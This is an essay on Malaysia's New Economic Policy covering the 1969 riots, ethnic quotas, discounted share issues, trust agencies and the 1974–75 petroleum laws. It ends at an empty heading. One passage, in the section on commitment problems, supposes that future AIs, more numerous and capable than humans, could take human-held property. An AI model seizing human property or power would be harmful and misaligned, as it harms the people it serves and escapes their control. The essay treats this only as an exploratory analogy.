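# Malaysia's New Economic Policy: redistribution without expulsion, and whether humans and AIs could reach a similar settlement

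## The 1969 riots and the problem the policy was meant to solve

Malaysia's government ran the New Economic Policy (NEP) from 1971 to 1990. It aimed to reduce poverty among all Malaysians and to break the link between a person's ethnicity and their place in the economy. The second aim meant moving jobs, university places and company shares towards Malays and the country's other indigenous peoples, whom officials group as Bumiputera ("sons of the soil"). The government drew up the policy after ethnic riots in the capital, Kuala Lumpur, in May 1969. The policy left most of the businesses of Chinese Malaysians, the largest minority, in private hands. Preferences for Bumiputera continued after the policy's planned end in 1990, and Malaysians still argue about them. Lee (2022), in *Malaysia's New Economic Policy*, describes a debate that has stayed polarised and made little progress for fifty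 years.

### How work came to follow ethnicity

Chinese miners came to the Malay peninsula for tin in the nineteenth century, and Britain used quarrels among miners, chiefs and Malay rulers as an occasion to take formal control in 1874. By 1885 Malaya produced more than half of the world's tin. Rubber followed in the 1890s. The big estates were mostly British, and by 1911 they had brought in over 126,000 workers from India. Colonial farm policy discouraged Malays from growing crops for export. Most stayed in villages and grew food for themselves and for local sale, but the British employed some as clerks in the administration.

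Gomez, in *New Economic Policy @50*, describes an ethnic division of labour at independence in 1957, in which Malays, Chinese and Indians mostly lived in different places and did different jobs. He adds that migration served foreign firms, mainly British ones, which owned most of the tin and rubber industries. The businesspeople Malay villagers met were Chinese traders and shopkeepers, but they were not the largest owners.

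In 1970 Malays made up a little over half of the peninsula's population, Chinese a little over a third and Indians about a tenth. According to *Dasar Ekonomi Baru*, an official Malay-language summary of the policy, 49.3 per cent of the peninsula's households lived below the poverty line that year. The rate was 64.8 per cent among Malays, 39.2 per cent among Indians and 26.0 per cent among Chinese. The average monthly income was 172 ringgit for a Malay household and 394 for a Chinese one. Malays held about two thirds of the jobs in agriculture, and Chinese held nearly 59 per cent of those in mining.

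A quarter of Chinese households were poor too, and some of them had less to fall back on than Malay farmers did. Tan Siew Sin, the finance minister and leader of the Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA), made this point in a July 1971 speech recorded in the Dewan Ra'ayat's *Penyata Rasmi* (1972), the official record of the lower house of parliament. Most of the rural poor were Malay, he said, but most of the urban poor were not, and the urban poor had no land to farm when work ran out. Even in the countryside, about half a million Chinese lived in "new villages", mostly on land they did not own.

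### The settlement of 1957

Malaya became independent on 31 August 1957. (It joined Singapore, Sarawak and North Borneo, now Sabah, to form Malaysia in 1963; Singapore left two years later.) The constitution gave each side something that the other had resisted. Many Chinese and Indian residents could now become citizens, and anyone born in the country from independence day onwards was a citizen by birth. Citizenship gave them votes and made it much harder for a later government to claim the power to send them "home".

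Malays received Article 153, which makes the king responsible for safeguarding their "special position" and the "legitimate interests" of the other communities. It allows the government to reserve for Malays a share of public service posts, scholarships and business licences, and later amendments extended this to the natives of Sabah and Sarawak. But the state may not use the article to take away a right or licence that someone already holds, and parliament may not restrict a trade solely to reserve it for Malays. Article 13 forbids the compulsory acquisition of property without adequate compensation.

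So the law allowed ethnic preference and protected existing owners fourteen years before the NEP. Governments used the preference lightly for the first twelve of those years. The Alliance, a coalition of the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), the MCA and a smaller Indian party, held power throughout and mostly left business alone.

### May 1969

In the general election of 10 May 1969, the Alliance kept its majority in parliament but won less than half of the vote. The MCA lost half of its seats. Two new parties with mainly Chinese support, the Democratic Action Party and Gerakan, led the challenge to the Alliance. Gerakan won control of Penang's state government, and in Selangor, the state around the capital, the opposition won as many state seats as the Alliance.

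Opposition supporters celebrated in Kuala Lumpur on the next two nights. Some of their processions went through Malay districts, where by several accounts marchers taunted the residents. UMNO called a procession for the evening of 13 May, starting from the house of Selangor's chief minister, and thousands of Malays came, some from the countryside and some with weapons. They heard about a fight between Chinese bystanders and Malays on their way to the rally. Shortly before 6:30 part of the crowd broke away into the nearby Chinese streets, burning cars and shops and killing people. Within 45 minutes the violence had spread across the city, and Chinese groups were attacking Malays in turn. According to the government's report, Chinese secret societies had prepared for trouble. John Slimming, who published an account of the riot later that year, wrote that the Chinese were taken by surprise and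 did not hit back for more than an hour.

The army moved in at about ten. Hospital staff reported that the first casualties were all Chinese with blade wounds, and that after about 10:30 nearly all were Chinese with gunshot wounds. Foreign correspondents reported seeing soldiers of the Royal Malay Regiment fire into Chinese shophouses for no apparent reason.

The police counted 196 dead: 143 Chinese, 25 Malays, 13 Indians and 15 others. The true number is probably higher. Western diplomats at the time put it near 600, Slimming estimated about 800 in the first week by including several hundred missing people, and some observers estimated more than a thousand. The police had authority to bury bodies without an inquest, which is one reason nobody can now establish the true number.

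The king declared a state of emergency and suspended parliament, which did not meet again until 1971. A National Operations Council under the deputy prime minister, Abdul Razak Hussein, governed in the meantime. Officials worked out the NEP under this council, without having to answer to parliament. Tunku Abdul Rahman, prime minister since independence, stepped down in 1970 and Razak succeeded him. The economist Jomo K. S. writes in his paper on the *New Economic Policy* that Razak's circle thought the Tunku had been too accommodating towards Chinese business.

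The new government considered the economic gap between the communities a main cause of the riots. This is plausible but incomplete. The immediate trigger was an election that many Malays saw as a threat to their political position, and poverty alone does not explain why the killing began three days after the vote. The government's view does have some limited support, because Petaling Jaya, a better-off suburb where neighbours of different ethnicity had similar incomes, was among the places least affected.

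### What the planners promised

Officials disagreed about the remedy. According to a history of the policy on the Economic History of Malaysia website (ehm.my), the government's Economic Planning Unit wanted to rely mainly on growth. The newer Department of National Unity, with advisers under the economist Just Faaland, wanted the state to intervene heavily and put racial inequality first. Razak sided with the second group. Non-Malay ministers and officials then softened the drafts, and Thong Yaw Hong of the Economic Planning Unit had the words "irrespective of race" added to the aim on poverty.

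Razak presented the policy to parliament on 12 July 1971 as part of the Second Malaysia Plan, which covered 1971 to 1975. The policy's first aim was to reduce and eventually eradicate poverty by raising incomes and creating jobs for all Malaysians. Its second, which planners called restructuring, was to even out the economic standing of the communities and, in time, to end what the Plan called the "identification of race with economic function". Both served the larger goal of national unity. In *The Second Malaysia Plan 1970-1975*, an opposition speech from the same week, Lim (1971) supported both aims but complained that the poverty aim looked "only incidental".

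The Plan came with an assurance that no group would "experience any loss or feel any sense of deprivation". According to the record of the Dewan Ra'ayat, Razak said in his speech that some people feared the government meant to take from those who had and give to those who had not. He said it had no such intention. Each group would keep what it already held, and the government would share out *new* opportunities more fairly.

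This was a strong promise, and for some goods nobody could keep it. A growing economy can produce more company shares and private jobs for everyone. But places at public universities and posts in government stay scarce even then, so reserving more of them for one group leaves fewer for the others. According to the history on ehm.my, this made the promise impossible to keep, and the promise caused some of the distrust that followed.

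Under the 1971 text, Malays and other indigenous people were to become, within one generation, "full partners in the economic life of the nation", but there was no 30 per cent target. A mid-term review in 1973 repeated the phrase. In a separate paper from 2021, Lee traces how the goal then narrowed. Internal drafts had contained numbers, but political resistance kept them out of the published Plan. By the Third Malaysia Plan of 1976, the goal for the generation had become Bumiputera ownership of 30 per cent of company share capital by 1990. Individuals were to own 7.4 percentage points of this, and public bodies acting on behalf of Bumiputera the other 22.6. Ownership got most of the attention, both then and since, but the government also had goals for employment. The World Bank noted that it wanted to raise the Malay share of jobs in the modern sectors from 32 per cent in 1975 to 50 per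 cent in 1990.

Share of company capital, in per cent:

| Owner | 1970 | 1971 | Goal for 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumiputera individuals and public bodies acting for them | 2.4 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Other Malaysians | about 34 (Chinese about 27) | 34.0 | 40 |
| Foreigners | about 63 | 61.7 | 30 |

The figures for 1971 and the goals come from *Dasar Ekonomi Baru*. For 1970, Lee gives 63 per cent for foreigners and Gomez gives 2.4 per cent for Bumiputera, which leaves about 34 per cent for everyone else. Writers on Malaysia usually quote the 27 per cent figure for Chinese owners, which is the least certain in the table. Gomez puts the foreign share at 69.3 per cent, about six points higher than Lee. The most likely explanation is nominee companies, which hold shares for owners whose names do not appear in the register. Some tabulations list these companies separately, and others seem to count them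 as foreign.

The table covers only limited companies and values their shares at face value rather than market price. It leaves out farmland, houses and unincorporated family shops, so it is a poor guide to who was rich in 1970. It does show that the planners expected the Bumiputera share to come from the foreign share, which was to fall by more than half. The share of other Malaysians was to rise from about 34 to 40 per cent.

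### Ways of moving wealth, and why promises about it are hard to believe

A government can change who owns a country's wealth in several ways, which differ in what happens to the current owners. In expropriation, the state takes property without the owner's consent and without full payment. Expulsion removes the owners, as when Idi Amin's government ordered most of Uganda's Asian residents to leave in 1972 and gave their businesses to others. Taxation takes only part of people's income or wealth, under a general rule.

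The NEP relied mostly on gradual transfer, in which the state steers new shares, licences, jobs and university places towards the group that is behind, and buys assets for it, while existing owners keep most of what they have. Their share of total wealth may shrink even as their own wealth grows. The line between this and expropriation is not always clear. If a firm can keep its licence only by selling shares to Bumiputera buyers for less than they are worth, the owner receives some money, but the state has imposed a loss equal to the difference.

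Gradual transfer takes decades, and for all that time the owners have to trust the government to stop where it said it would. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Suppose a baker would gladly teach an apprentice everything she knows if he then worked for her for five years at a modest wage, and he would gladly accept. Even if he is sincere at the start, his incentives will change once he has the skills, because he can then earn more elsewhere and no court will force him to stay. The baker can see this coming, so she does not teach him, and both end up worse off.

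Chinese business owners faced something similar in 1971. Razak may well have meant what he told parliament, but he could not bind the prime ministers after him, who would lead the same majority and command the same army and police. The constitution protected property, but a large enough majority in parliament could amend it. Owners who did not believe the promise had reason to stop investing or move their money abroad, and then the growth meant to provide the new opportunities would not have come.

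How this turned out is relevant to thinking about the future of AI. Humans own nearly everything today, but if AI systems become more numerous than humans, more capable at most work, and able to act on their own behalf, humans could become a minority that lives largely on its property, among agents with the power to take it. No published work seems to apply the Malaysian case to this question, so the comparison is exploratory. One clear difference is that Malaysia's majority began behind the minority in business, while these AIs would be ahead.

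## How shares, jobs and university places were transferred

Most of the policy's measures formally fitted Razak's promise to share out only new opportunities. They applied to new student intakes, ministry vacancies and new issues of company shares. But issuing new shares can lower the value of existing ones, and two petroleum laws, in 1974 and 1975, reduced rights that companies already held.

### Universities, government posts, contracts and houses

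In 1971 parliament added a clause on higher education to Article 153. It let the king direct a university to reserve a reasonable proportion of places for Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak on any course with more qualified applicants than places. As an invented example, suppose a course has 100 places and marks alone would give 30 of them to Malays. If the university has to reserve 55 places, 25 other applicants lose theirs, and nobody compensates them. Rich Chinese and Indian families could send their children to universities in Britain or Australia instead, but poor ones usually could not, so the quota probably harmed poor families most.

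The MCA and Gerakan, the Chinese-based parties in the governing coalition, noticed the conflict with Razak's promise of no loss. According to Lee, they invoked the promise when they assessed the Third Malaysia Plan in 1976. The MCA's president, Lee San Choon, said that nobody need fear for the promise if the economy grew as fast as planned, but complaints about university admissions returned.

Malays had preference in government jobs before the NEP. The senior administrative service had taken four Malays for every non-Malay since the early 1950s, and after 1971 the state was hiring for many more agencies and companies. Non-Malay officials kept their posts, but the preference disadvantaged non-Malays who applied later, and again nobody compensated them.

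Licences and contracts worked differently, because the recipient could make money from one straight away. A permit to run a bus route or cut timber is valuable because the state issues only a few. When a reserved contract goes to a firm that charges more than the cheapest bidder, taxpayers of every ethnicity pay the difference. *Privatisation and Capital Accumulation in Malaysia* (Tan, 2002) reviews research which found that licences, contracts and concessions helped Malay businesspeople expand their businesses quickly and gave UMNO a way to reward its supporters, and that political loyalty came to count for more than technical competence.

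The motorway that runs the length of the peninsula shows how large these rewards could be. UMNO's holding company, Fleet Holdings, had borrowed heavily to buy other businesses. According to Thillainathan, in *Early post-independence Malay entry into business*, the party used its hold on the government to award the toll concession, on favourable terms, to a company that it or its nominees controlled. The public highway authority handed over about half of the road already built. The state also guaranteed a minimum amount of traffic and lent the company a large sum at below-market interest. The party was therefore the first to benefit, while taxpayers carried much of the risk. Opponents challenged the award in court as a conflict of interest, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in July 1988.

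Housing preferences came mainly from the state governments, which control land. They typically required developers to reserve at least 30 per cent of the homes in a new project for Bumiputera buyers, at a discount of 5 to 15 per cent. Developers bear the discount at first, but where demand is strong they can pass part of it on to Chinese, Indian and other buyers by charging them more. The discount does not depend on income, so a rich Bumiputera buyer of an expensive house saves more than a poor Bumiputera buyer of a cheap one.

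### New shares below the market price

To meet the 30 per cent target, the government had to get shares to people who owned almost none. One method was to make companies allocate shares in return for something they wanted from the state. Lee (2021) explains that the government required companies to allocate 30 per cent of their shares to Bumiputera when they listed on the stock exchange. It set the same condition, with various exemptions, for foreign investments and, under the Industrial Co-ordination Act of 1975, for manufacturing licences. According to Thillainathan, Malays received these shares on preferential terms, often below the market price.

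The cost to the existing owners depends on that price. Suppose a firm has 100 shares worth 2 ringgit each. It must issue enough new shares to Bumiputera buyers for them to hold 30 per cent of the enlarged company, and they pay 1 ringgit per share.

If the firm issues *n* new shares, then *n* / (100 + *n*) must equal 0.3, so *n* is about 42.9. The buyers pay in 42.9 ringgit, which raises the firm's value to 242.9 ringgit, or 1.70 ringgit for each of its 142.9 shares. The old owners' 100 shares fall in value from 200 ringgit to 170, a loss of 30 ringgit, or 15 per cent. The new owners gain the same 30 ringgit, because they paid 42.9 ringgit for shares worth 72.9.

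The table compares this with other ways of reaching 30 per cent in the same firm.

| Method | Value of each share afterwards (ringgit) | Old owners' loss (ringgit) |
|---|---|---|
| The state confiscates 30 existing shares | 2.00 | 60 |
| The firm gives away 42.9 new shares | 1.40 | 60 |
| The firm sells 42.9 new shares at 1 ringgit | 1.70 | 30 |
| The firm sells 42.9 new shares at 2 ringgit | 2.00 | 0 |

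The old owners' percentage loss is 30 per cent multiplied by the discount. A 50 per cent discount costs them 15 per cent, and a 10 per cent discount costs them 3 per cent. A 100 per cent discount costs them 30 per cent, the same as confiscation. How close an issue came to confiscation therefore depended on its price, which the government could influence.

The example assumes that the firm has a good use for the new money. It also leaves out two things that matter in practice. Firms that list on a stock exchange tend to sell their shares slightly below their value to any buyer, so the policy did not cause the whole discount. The owners also lose votes, even when they lose no money. A family with 60 of the original 100 shares has only 42 per cent of the votes after the new issue, whatever the price, and can no longer be sure of choosing the directors.

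A family could avoid the listing rule by keeping its company private and not raising money from the public, but it was harder to operate without a licence. Lee argues in his 2022 article that compulsory transfers of shares in existing private companies plainly broke the promise that only new wealth would be affected.

The discount did not reach most Malays, who had no savings to buy shares with. According to Tan's review, well-connected Malays could use it because state-controlled banks lent them large sums and state rules gave them access to cheap shares. In the example, a buyer who borrows 1 ringgit gets a share worth 1.70, and can sell it, repay the loan and keep 70 sen without risking any savings. If the new buyer is not Bumiputera, the Bumiputera stake in the company falls again, and the old owners' loss has not advanced the 30 per cent target.

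### Trust agencies

Trust agencies, the public bodies that were to hold most of the Bumiputera share, bought company shares with public money. The Bumiputera they acted for needed no savings of their own and could not sell the shares. Taxpayers of every ethnicity paid for the purchases, while the previous shareholders received the price they had agreed to.

PERNAS (Perbadanan Nasional, the National Corporation) was the most important in the 1970s. According to Thillainathan, its ventures into commerce, including trade with China, were unsuccessful. It did better as a junior partner of multinational companies, which made it their sole distributor for sales to the government, a customer it was unlikely to lose. It also bought 30 per cent of a large bank and took over British tin companies from the late 1970s.

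The states set up their own economic development corporations, and most of those that went into industry or commerce between 1971 and 1985 failed badly, despite large federal grants. Selangor's corporation succeeded in property, and Johor's in plantations and health care. According to the research Tan reviews, one reason for the failures was that politicians on the boards pushed for projects that would help them politically, with little regard for whether the projects could make money.

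By the mid-1970s some of the agencies owned profitable companies, and Malay business associations pressed the government to sell these to their members at cost. They repeated the demand at a congress in June 1980. A successful company was likely to be worth much more than it had cost, so such sales would have given the difference to a fairly small number of people.

The government extended share ownership to a wider group in 1981, when Permodalan Nasional Berhad (PNB), the National Equity Corporation, launched a unit trust. Small savers bought units in a common pool of shares in companies that state bodies had already acquired. Only Bumiputera could buy units, and they could sell them only back to the fund, so savers who needed cash could sell quickly without reducing the Bumiputera share of any company. But a saver needed some money to join, and those with more money could buy more units.

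The trust agencies did not always keep public and private interests apart. Daim Zainuddin, a Bumiputera businessman who also oversaw UMNO's companies, bought 41 per cent of United Malayan Banking Corporation a week before he became finance minister in July 1984. The other main shareholder was PERNAS, an agency set up to hold wealth for Bumiputera in general. When the bank issued new shares in 1985, PERNAS chose not to take up its portion, and Daim bought it and gained a majority. A cabinet directive in 1986 then required ministers to give up their shares in public companies, and he sold the whole stake to PERNAS. Thillainathan quotes a bankers' estimate that Daim's family companies gained almost 100 million ringgit in cash.

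### The Guthrie purchase of 1981

British companies still owned many of Malaysia's largest rubber and oil palm estates in the 1970s. Other newly independent countries had nationalised such firms, but Malaysia's government bought them instead. It decided against nationalisation because, according to the New Straits Times' *Recalling Guthrie Dawn Raid* (2020), it needed foreign investment to build up industry and had seen what nationalisation did elsewhere.

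Guthrie was one of the country's three largest plantation companies. Sime Darby, another of the three, was by then controlled by PERNAS. It tried to take over Guthrie and narrowly failed, but the attempt left state bodies with about 30 per cent of Guthrie's shares. The government had reason to hurry, because Bumiputera share ownership had reached only 12.4 per cent in 1980, about four points behind schedule, according to official figures cited in *Imperial icons to Malaysian flagships*, a history of British business in the country.

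On the morning of 7 September 1981, PNB's brokers began buying Guthrie shares on the London Stock Exchange. This was a "dawn raid", in which a buyer picks up large blocks of shares as soon as the market opens, before the company's directors can organise a defence or the price can rise far. *The ‘Unfinished Business’ of Malaysia's Decolonisation* (Yacob and White, 2009) reports that the company passed into Malaysian control in less than four hours.

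The raid did not break the British takeover code, but the rules became stricter afterwards. In October Mahathir Mohamad, who had become prime minister in July, told government departments to buy British goods only as a last resort, partly because the stricter rules angered him. Thillainathan thinks the purchase was not disguised nationalisation, because PNB paid market prices.

This seems right about Guthrie, since each seller chose to sell. The directors lost their company against their will, but directors of any listed company run that risk. Buying the shares also did not make PNB richer, because PNB paid the shareholders in London about what the shares were worth. The purchase moved ownership and control of the estates to Malaysia, but Bumiputera savers gained wealth only to the extent that public money had paid for the shares on their behalf.

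The market price protects sellers less when the buyer also makes the rules. Thillainathan mentions that Malaysia had declined to renew some British mining leases as they expired, and that this may have lowered the share prices of the tin companies it wanted to buy, since a mine that will lose its lease is worth less. A state that declines to renew a lease and then buys the company at the market price pays for only part of what it takes. It is unclear whether officials planned this, but the effect on sellers would be much the same either way.

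### The petroleum laws of 1974 and 1975

The government went furthest with oil. Under the constitution, minerals on land belonged to the states. Sabah and Sarawak also had rights to oil under the continental shelf, the seabed beyond their territorial waters, because Britain had extended their boundaries in 1954. According to *Changes in the Federal-State Ownership and Exploitation of Petroleum Resources in Malaysia* (1982), an emergency ordinance transferred these offshore rights to the federal government on 8 November 1969, while parliament was suspended, together with the payments due under existing offshore leases. The oil companies kept their leases. Because of the emergency, the federal government did not need the consent of the two states, most of whose people were themselves Bumiputera.

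Companies found more oil and gas in 1973 and 1974, just as the world price soared. The Petroleum Development Act of 1974 provided for a national oil company, Petronas, and gave it ownership of all the petroleum in the country. Jaginder Singh (1976), in *The Legal Structure and Attendant Problems of the National Petroleum Corporation*, describes this as, in effect, nationalisation, and names the 30 per cent target as a crucial reason for it. Petronas could insist, for example, that oil rig operators buy food and equipment from firms with Bumiputera shareholders.

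The transfer of a state's rights needed its signature, and most of the early agreements gave the state 5 per cent of the value of production in return. Jaginder Singh doubted that this was full compensation for Sarawak and Pahang, which had already negotiated contracts for a share of the oil itself. No state was legally obliged to sign, but one that refused could expect trouble with its federal funding. Seven had signed by July 1975.

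The oil companies had contracts with the states or the federal government, most of them for two years or more. The Act ended these contracts six months after it came into force unless the prime minister granted an extension, which put the companies under pressure to accept new terms quickly. It also protected Petronas from claims for damages because, Jaginder Singh argued, an act of parliament would have ended the contract and Petronas would not have broken it. A company could therefore lose the remaining years of a valid contract and have nobody to sue. Of the instruments of the period, this provision comes closest to the definition of expropriation.

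Petronas also gained control of refining, petrochemicals and, from 1975, the sale of petrol. Existing businesses could continue, but they had to apply to the prime minister for permission, and he could attach conditions. Penalties for disobeying included fines of up to a million ringgit, five years in prison and the loss of plant and machinery. Company directors were personally liable.

The amendment of 1975 also introduced "management shares". Every company that refined or sold petroleum products would have to issue shares to Petronas equal to at least 1 per cent of its capital. Petronas would pay the market price if the company was listed, and otherwise a price the prime minister considered fair. These were ordinary shares for most purposes, but each carried 500 votes on appointing or dismissing a director or any member of staff.

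In a company with 100 shares, one of them a management share, Petronas has 500 votes on who should run the company and all the other shareholders together have 99. Jaginder Singh wrote that the others could still outvote Petronas if it held only the minimum, but this cannot be right if the shares are of equal size. BP read the law more accurately. Salient's *British Petroleum concern over Petroleum Development Act* (1975) reported BP's warning that Petronas would be able to hire and dismiss people in any oil business in Malaysia, and that the law could cause uncertainty among investors in other industries. BP had over 90 petrol stations in the country but no wells or refineries.

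In the earlier example, the owners would have lost no money, because Petronas was to pay the full price of an ordinary share. But they would have lost control of their companies, and the price included no compensation for that.

The constitution might not have helped the owners. Jaginder Singh argued that Article 13, the rule on adequate compensation, did not apply because an unissued share does not belong to anyone. Indian courts had also held that the right to manage a company is not property. If he was right, the same reasoning covered the discounted share issues in ordinary companies, and the constitution did not protect owners when the state reduced the value of their shares, or their power over the company, without taking any shares from them.

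The government backed away from management shares before it had made much use of them. The law allowed Petronas to demand as many of these shares as it liked, and oil companies and other foreign investors protested, even though the prime minister and the chairman of Petronas had said repeatedly that they did not intend to nationalise any business. By June 1976 the chairman had announced that foreign oil companies would not have to issue the shares, although the provision was still law. The companies did not get their old contracts back. By the end of the year Shell and Esso had signed new ones, under which they kept producing the oil and Petronas took most of the profit.

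## The view that an elite bargain restrained the majority

The Malaysian government used its petroleum laws to end valid contracts. It did nothing so drastic to Chinese-owned business, although it controlled parliament and the army. One explanation is that the leaders of the main communities were used to governing together. On this view, Malay leaders settled for a limited transfer because their Chinese partners had something to offer them, Chinese leaders accepted it because the alternative was worse, and both groups of leaders could persuade their followers to go along.

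Most of the political scientists who developed this idea wanted to know why Malaysia stayed stable, and they wrote less about property. The idea can explain why there was no confiscation only if the Chinese leaders who shared a cabinet with Malay leaders could also withhold something the Malay leaders wanted.

### How a bargain between leaders could work

The political scientist Arend Lijphart used the term "consociational democracy" for a system in which a cartel of leaders keeps a deeply divided country stable. Every large community has leaders in the government and can veto decisions that threaten it. Public posts and money go to the communities roughly in proportion to their size, and each community runs its own cultural affairs. The leaders compromise in private and then persuade their followers to accept the result. Lijphart counted Malaysia as an example starting in 1955, when the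 Alliance won its first national election.

The best evidence for a Chinese veto on economic policy comes from that election. According to *Chinese Responses to Malay Hegemony in Peninsular Malaysia 1957-96* (Heng 1996), UMNO had drafted an economic programme much like the later NEP, with preferences for Malays in education, licences, loans and private jobs. It was more radical than the NEP in one respect, because it would have outlawed the private firms that processed, transported and sold what Malay farmers grew, and left that trade to state-owned cooperatives. MCA leaders persuaded UMNO to drop the programme. They argued that curbing Chinese business would do little for poor Malays, because British and other Western owners held most of the country's wealth, and that the Alliance could not risk alienating Chinese voters. The MCA also paid most of the election costs, and the head of the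 Chinese chambers of commerce put together the manifesto that the Alliance used instead.

The MCA blocked a similar plan in 1963. The agriculture minister, Abdul Aziz Ishak, wanted state-run rice mills so that Malay farmers would depend less on Chinese millers and traders. Tan Siew Sin, by then finance minister and president of the MCA, persuaded the prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, to dismiss Aziz. The Tunku later wrote that Aziz had confiscated the licences of Chinese millers, and compared this to robbing Peter to pay Paul. A Malay prime minister had dismissed a Malay minister for taking from Chinese businesses, as the bargain view would predict.

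In *Democracy Without Consensus* (1975), the political scientist Von Vorys, who watched Malaysia rebuild its political system after the riots, describes the independence settlement as a contract among the communities. He calls the small group of leaders who ran the country the "Directorate". It needed cohesion among the leaders ("horizontal solidarity") and popular support in each community ("vertical mobilization").

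These two needs can conflict, because a leader who makes concessions to his colleagues may lose his voters. In 1959 the MCA's president, Lim Chong Eu, demanded official status for Mandarin and 40 parliamentary candidates for his party instead of 31. The Tunku replied that the Alliance would fight the election without the MCA, and the MCA's committee then abandoned Lim by a close vote. Under Tan, who became president in 1961, the MCA supported laws that ended state funding for Chinese-language secondary schools and made Malay the only official language. The leaders stayed united, but in 1969 the MCA won only 13 of the 33 seats it contested. It received 13.5 per cent of the vote, about half as much as the opposition parties with mainly Chinese support.

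### Votes and fear

Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, thinks Malaysia was never consociational. It had no minority veto or proportionality, and it had no grand coalition because Malay and Chinese parties also sat in opposition. In his view the Alliance held together because its parties needed one another's votes. UMNO had turned to Chinese voters in the 1950s to fend off a popular Malay rival.

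To see how this could restrain a Malay party, suppose a constituency has 60 Malay and 40 Chinese voters, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The Malay vote splits 32 to 28 between UMNO and an Islamic party. If all the Chinese vote for a Chinese opposition party, it wins with 40. But if 15 of them vote for UMNO's candidate, he wins with 47. He cannot promise to confiscate Chinese shops without risking those 15 votes and his seat.

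This restraint depends on where the constituency boundaries are. Suppose officials redraw the constituency to have 80 Malay voters and 20 Chinese, and the Malay vote splits in the same proportion. UMNO then gets about 43 votes to the Islamic party's 37, and wins without any Chinese votes. According to Horowitz, this is roughly how the system decayed. Successive redrawings packed Chinese voters into a few large constituencies. By Heng's figures, Chinese voters were a majority in 36.5 per cent of constituencies on the peninsula in 1959, almost exactly their share of the electorate, but by 1984 Malays were a majority in 70 per cent.

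Even at the start, UMNO probably had reasons beyond votes for its partnership with the MCA. Only about a tenth of registered voters were Chinese in 1955, and Britain would hand power only to a multiracial leadership. Once Britain had left, UMNO no longer needed the MCA to meet that condition.

In *Ordering Power*, a comparison of seven Southeast Asian countries, Slater argues that fear holds elites together. When business owners, officials and army officers all think that unrest threatens their lives and property, and that ordinary competitive politics cannot contain it, they may form what he calls a "protection pact". They support a stronger and more authoritarian state, and pay it more tax, in return for order. They need not like or trust one another, and the pact may involve coercion.

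Malaysia's leaders had much to fear. Nakanishi, in a Japanese review of the book, summarises Slater's account of how the fear built up. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the mainly Chinese communist party took revenge on Malays who had worked with the Japanese, and Malays retaliated. A communist insurgency from 1948 to 1960 claimed victims in the towns as well as the countryside. Riots killed 36 people in Singapore in 1964 and 29 in Penang in 1967, before the riots of May 1969.

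Slater's theory gives a good reason why Chinese business leaders would pay, but a weaker one for why the state did not go further. A government that relies partly on taxing the rich benefits when they stay in business, and Slater ranks Malaysia among the postcolonial states that were best at collecting income and company taxes. But the state would have had this revenue motive for sparing Chinese businesses even without a bargain.

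Slater borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's distinction between a protector, who offers protection from a danger he does not control, and a racketeer, who produces the danger and then sells protection from it. UMNO did not create the communist insurgency, but a crowd it had called together began the killing on 13 May, and soldiers of a Malay regiment reportedly fired into Chinese shophouses. To many Chinese families in Kuala Lumpur, the arrangement after 1969 must have looked closer to a racket. Heng writes that the Chinese learned from the riots that they could not win a showdown, and that they gradually accepted a subordinate place in politics.

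### The argument over the policy, 1969 to 1971

Razak, who headed the emergency government, opened a National Consultative Council in January 1970. Representatives of political parties, religious groups, trade unions and other bodies met in private to discuss relations between the communities. The Democratic Action Party (DAP), the largest Chinese-based opposition party, did not join.

Officials drafted the economic policy elsewhere. *A rare glimpse into NEP's origins*, a 2019 Free Malaysia Today column, describes a group of officials from the Economic Planning Unit, the treasury, the central bank and the statistics department that met at least weekly. Thong Yaw Hong, from the growth-first planning unit, led the discussions, and Just Faaland, from the redistribution side, took part. Razak and Ghazali Shafie, the minister who headed the Department of National Unity, gave the group its guidelines.

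Lee quotes internal papers from the side that favoured redistribution. Within weeks of the riots, Faaland complained that economic policy had no plan for racial balance. In a second paper he put racial balance above national growth. On 18 March 1970 the unity department sent all government departments a directive titled "The New Economic Policy". Its three objectives were to reduce economic disparities between the races, create jobs and promote growth. If these conflicted, the first was to be "the overriding target".

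Faaland gave an insider's account of this dispute in a 1990 book with Jack Parkinson and Rais Saniman, another member of the drafting group. Lee finds the book invaluable but thinks the three judge their own work too kindly.

Ramon Navaratnam, who represented the treasury in the group, told Free Malaysia Today that he thought the proposals were "overdoing it". He went to his minister, Tan Siew Sin, and found that nobody had told him about the drafting. Tan telephoned Razak while Navaratnam was in the room and said a finance minister ought to know about such a plan. Razak answered that the work was still technical and that he would explain everything later. Tan asked Navaratnam to keep him informed and began to press in cabinet for changes. Navaratnam says the mood in the group then improved, and that the promise to fight poverty "regardless of race" dates from this time.

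Others credit Thong with that phrase. Both accounts could be true, since Thong led the group and Tan could support him in cabinet. Navaratnam was recalling events he took part in half a century earlier, so he may overstate how much Tan's intervention changed. Even if he is right, his account gives only limited support to the idea of government by a cartel of leaders, because Tan had to learn of the most important economic policy since independence from one of his own officials, which would not have happened if he had held a veto.

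The assurance that no group would experience loss or deprivation came out of the same dispute. Lee describes it as a compromise between ethnic interests rather than a matter of principle. The published Plan also no longer put reducing racial disparities ahead of growth, and it placed less emphasis on redistribution in general. These changes were of some use to the minorities, who could later hold the government to its own words. But the Plan gave little detail about how the state would use preferences and set no clear limit on them.

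The advocates of redistribution do not seem to have wanted confiscation. Faaland put racial balance above growth, but in the same paper he wrote that Malays should gain a balanced share of the modern economy, though not through redistribution from non-Malays. So Tan and Thong moderated a plan that already excluded direct transfers. The leaders' bargaining affected how fast and how openly the government favoured Malays, but it is hard to credit that bargaining with preventing confiscation, which the main planners had not proposed.

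Defenders of the bargain view could reply that years of governing together had already narrowed what the planners would consider. In 1955 UMNO was willing to abolish a whole class of private business until its partners persuaded it not to. This reply may be partly right, but it needs evidence that Razak's planners were more cautious *because* of the MCA. They could also have been thinking of investors, or of what had happened to nationalised industries in other countries.

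The MCA had little reason for confidence after what had happened to an earlier promise. According to Heng, the Tunku had told the party orally during the independence negotiations that the government would review the special rights of Malays after fifteen years and eventually end them. By 1972, when the fifteen years were up, the Tunku had left office, the NEP had greatly extended the preferences, and parliament had restricted public debate about them.

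### From the Alliance to Barisan Nasional

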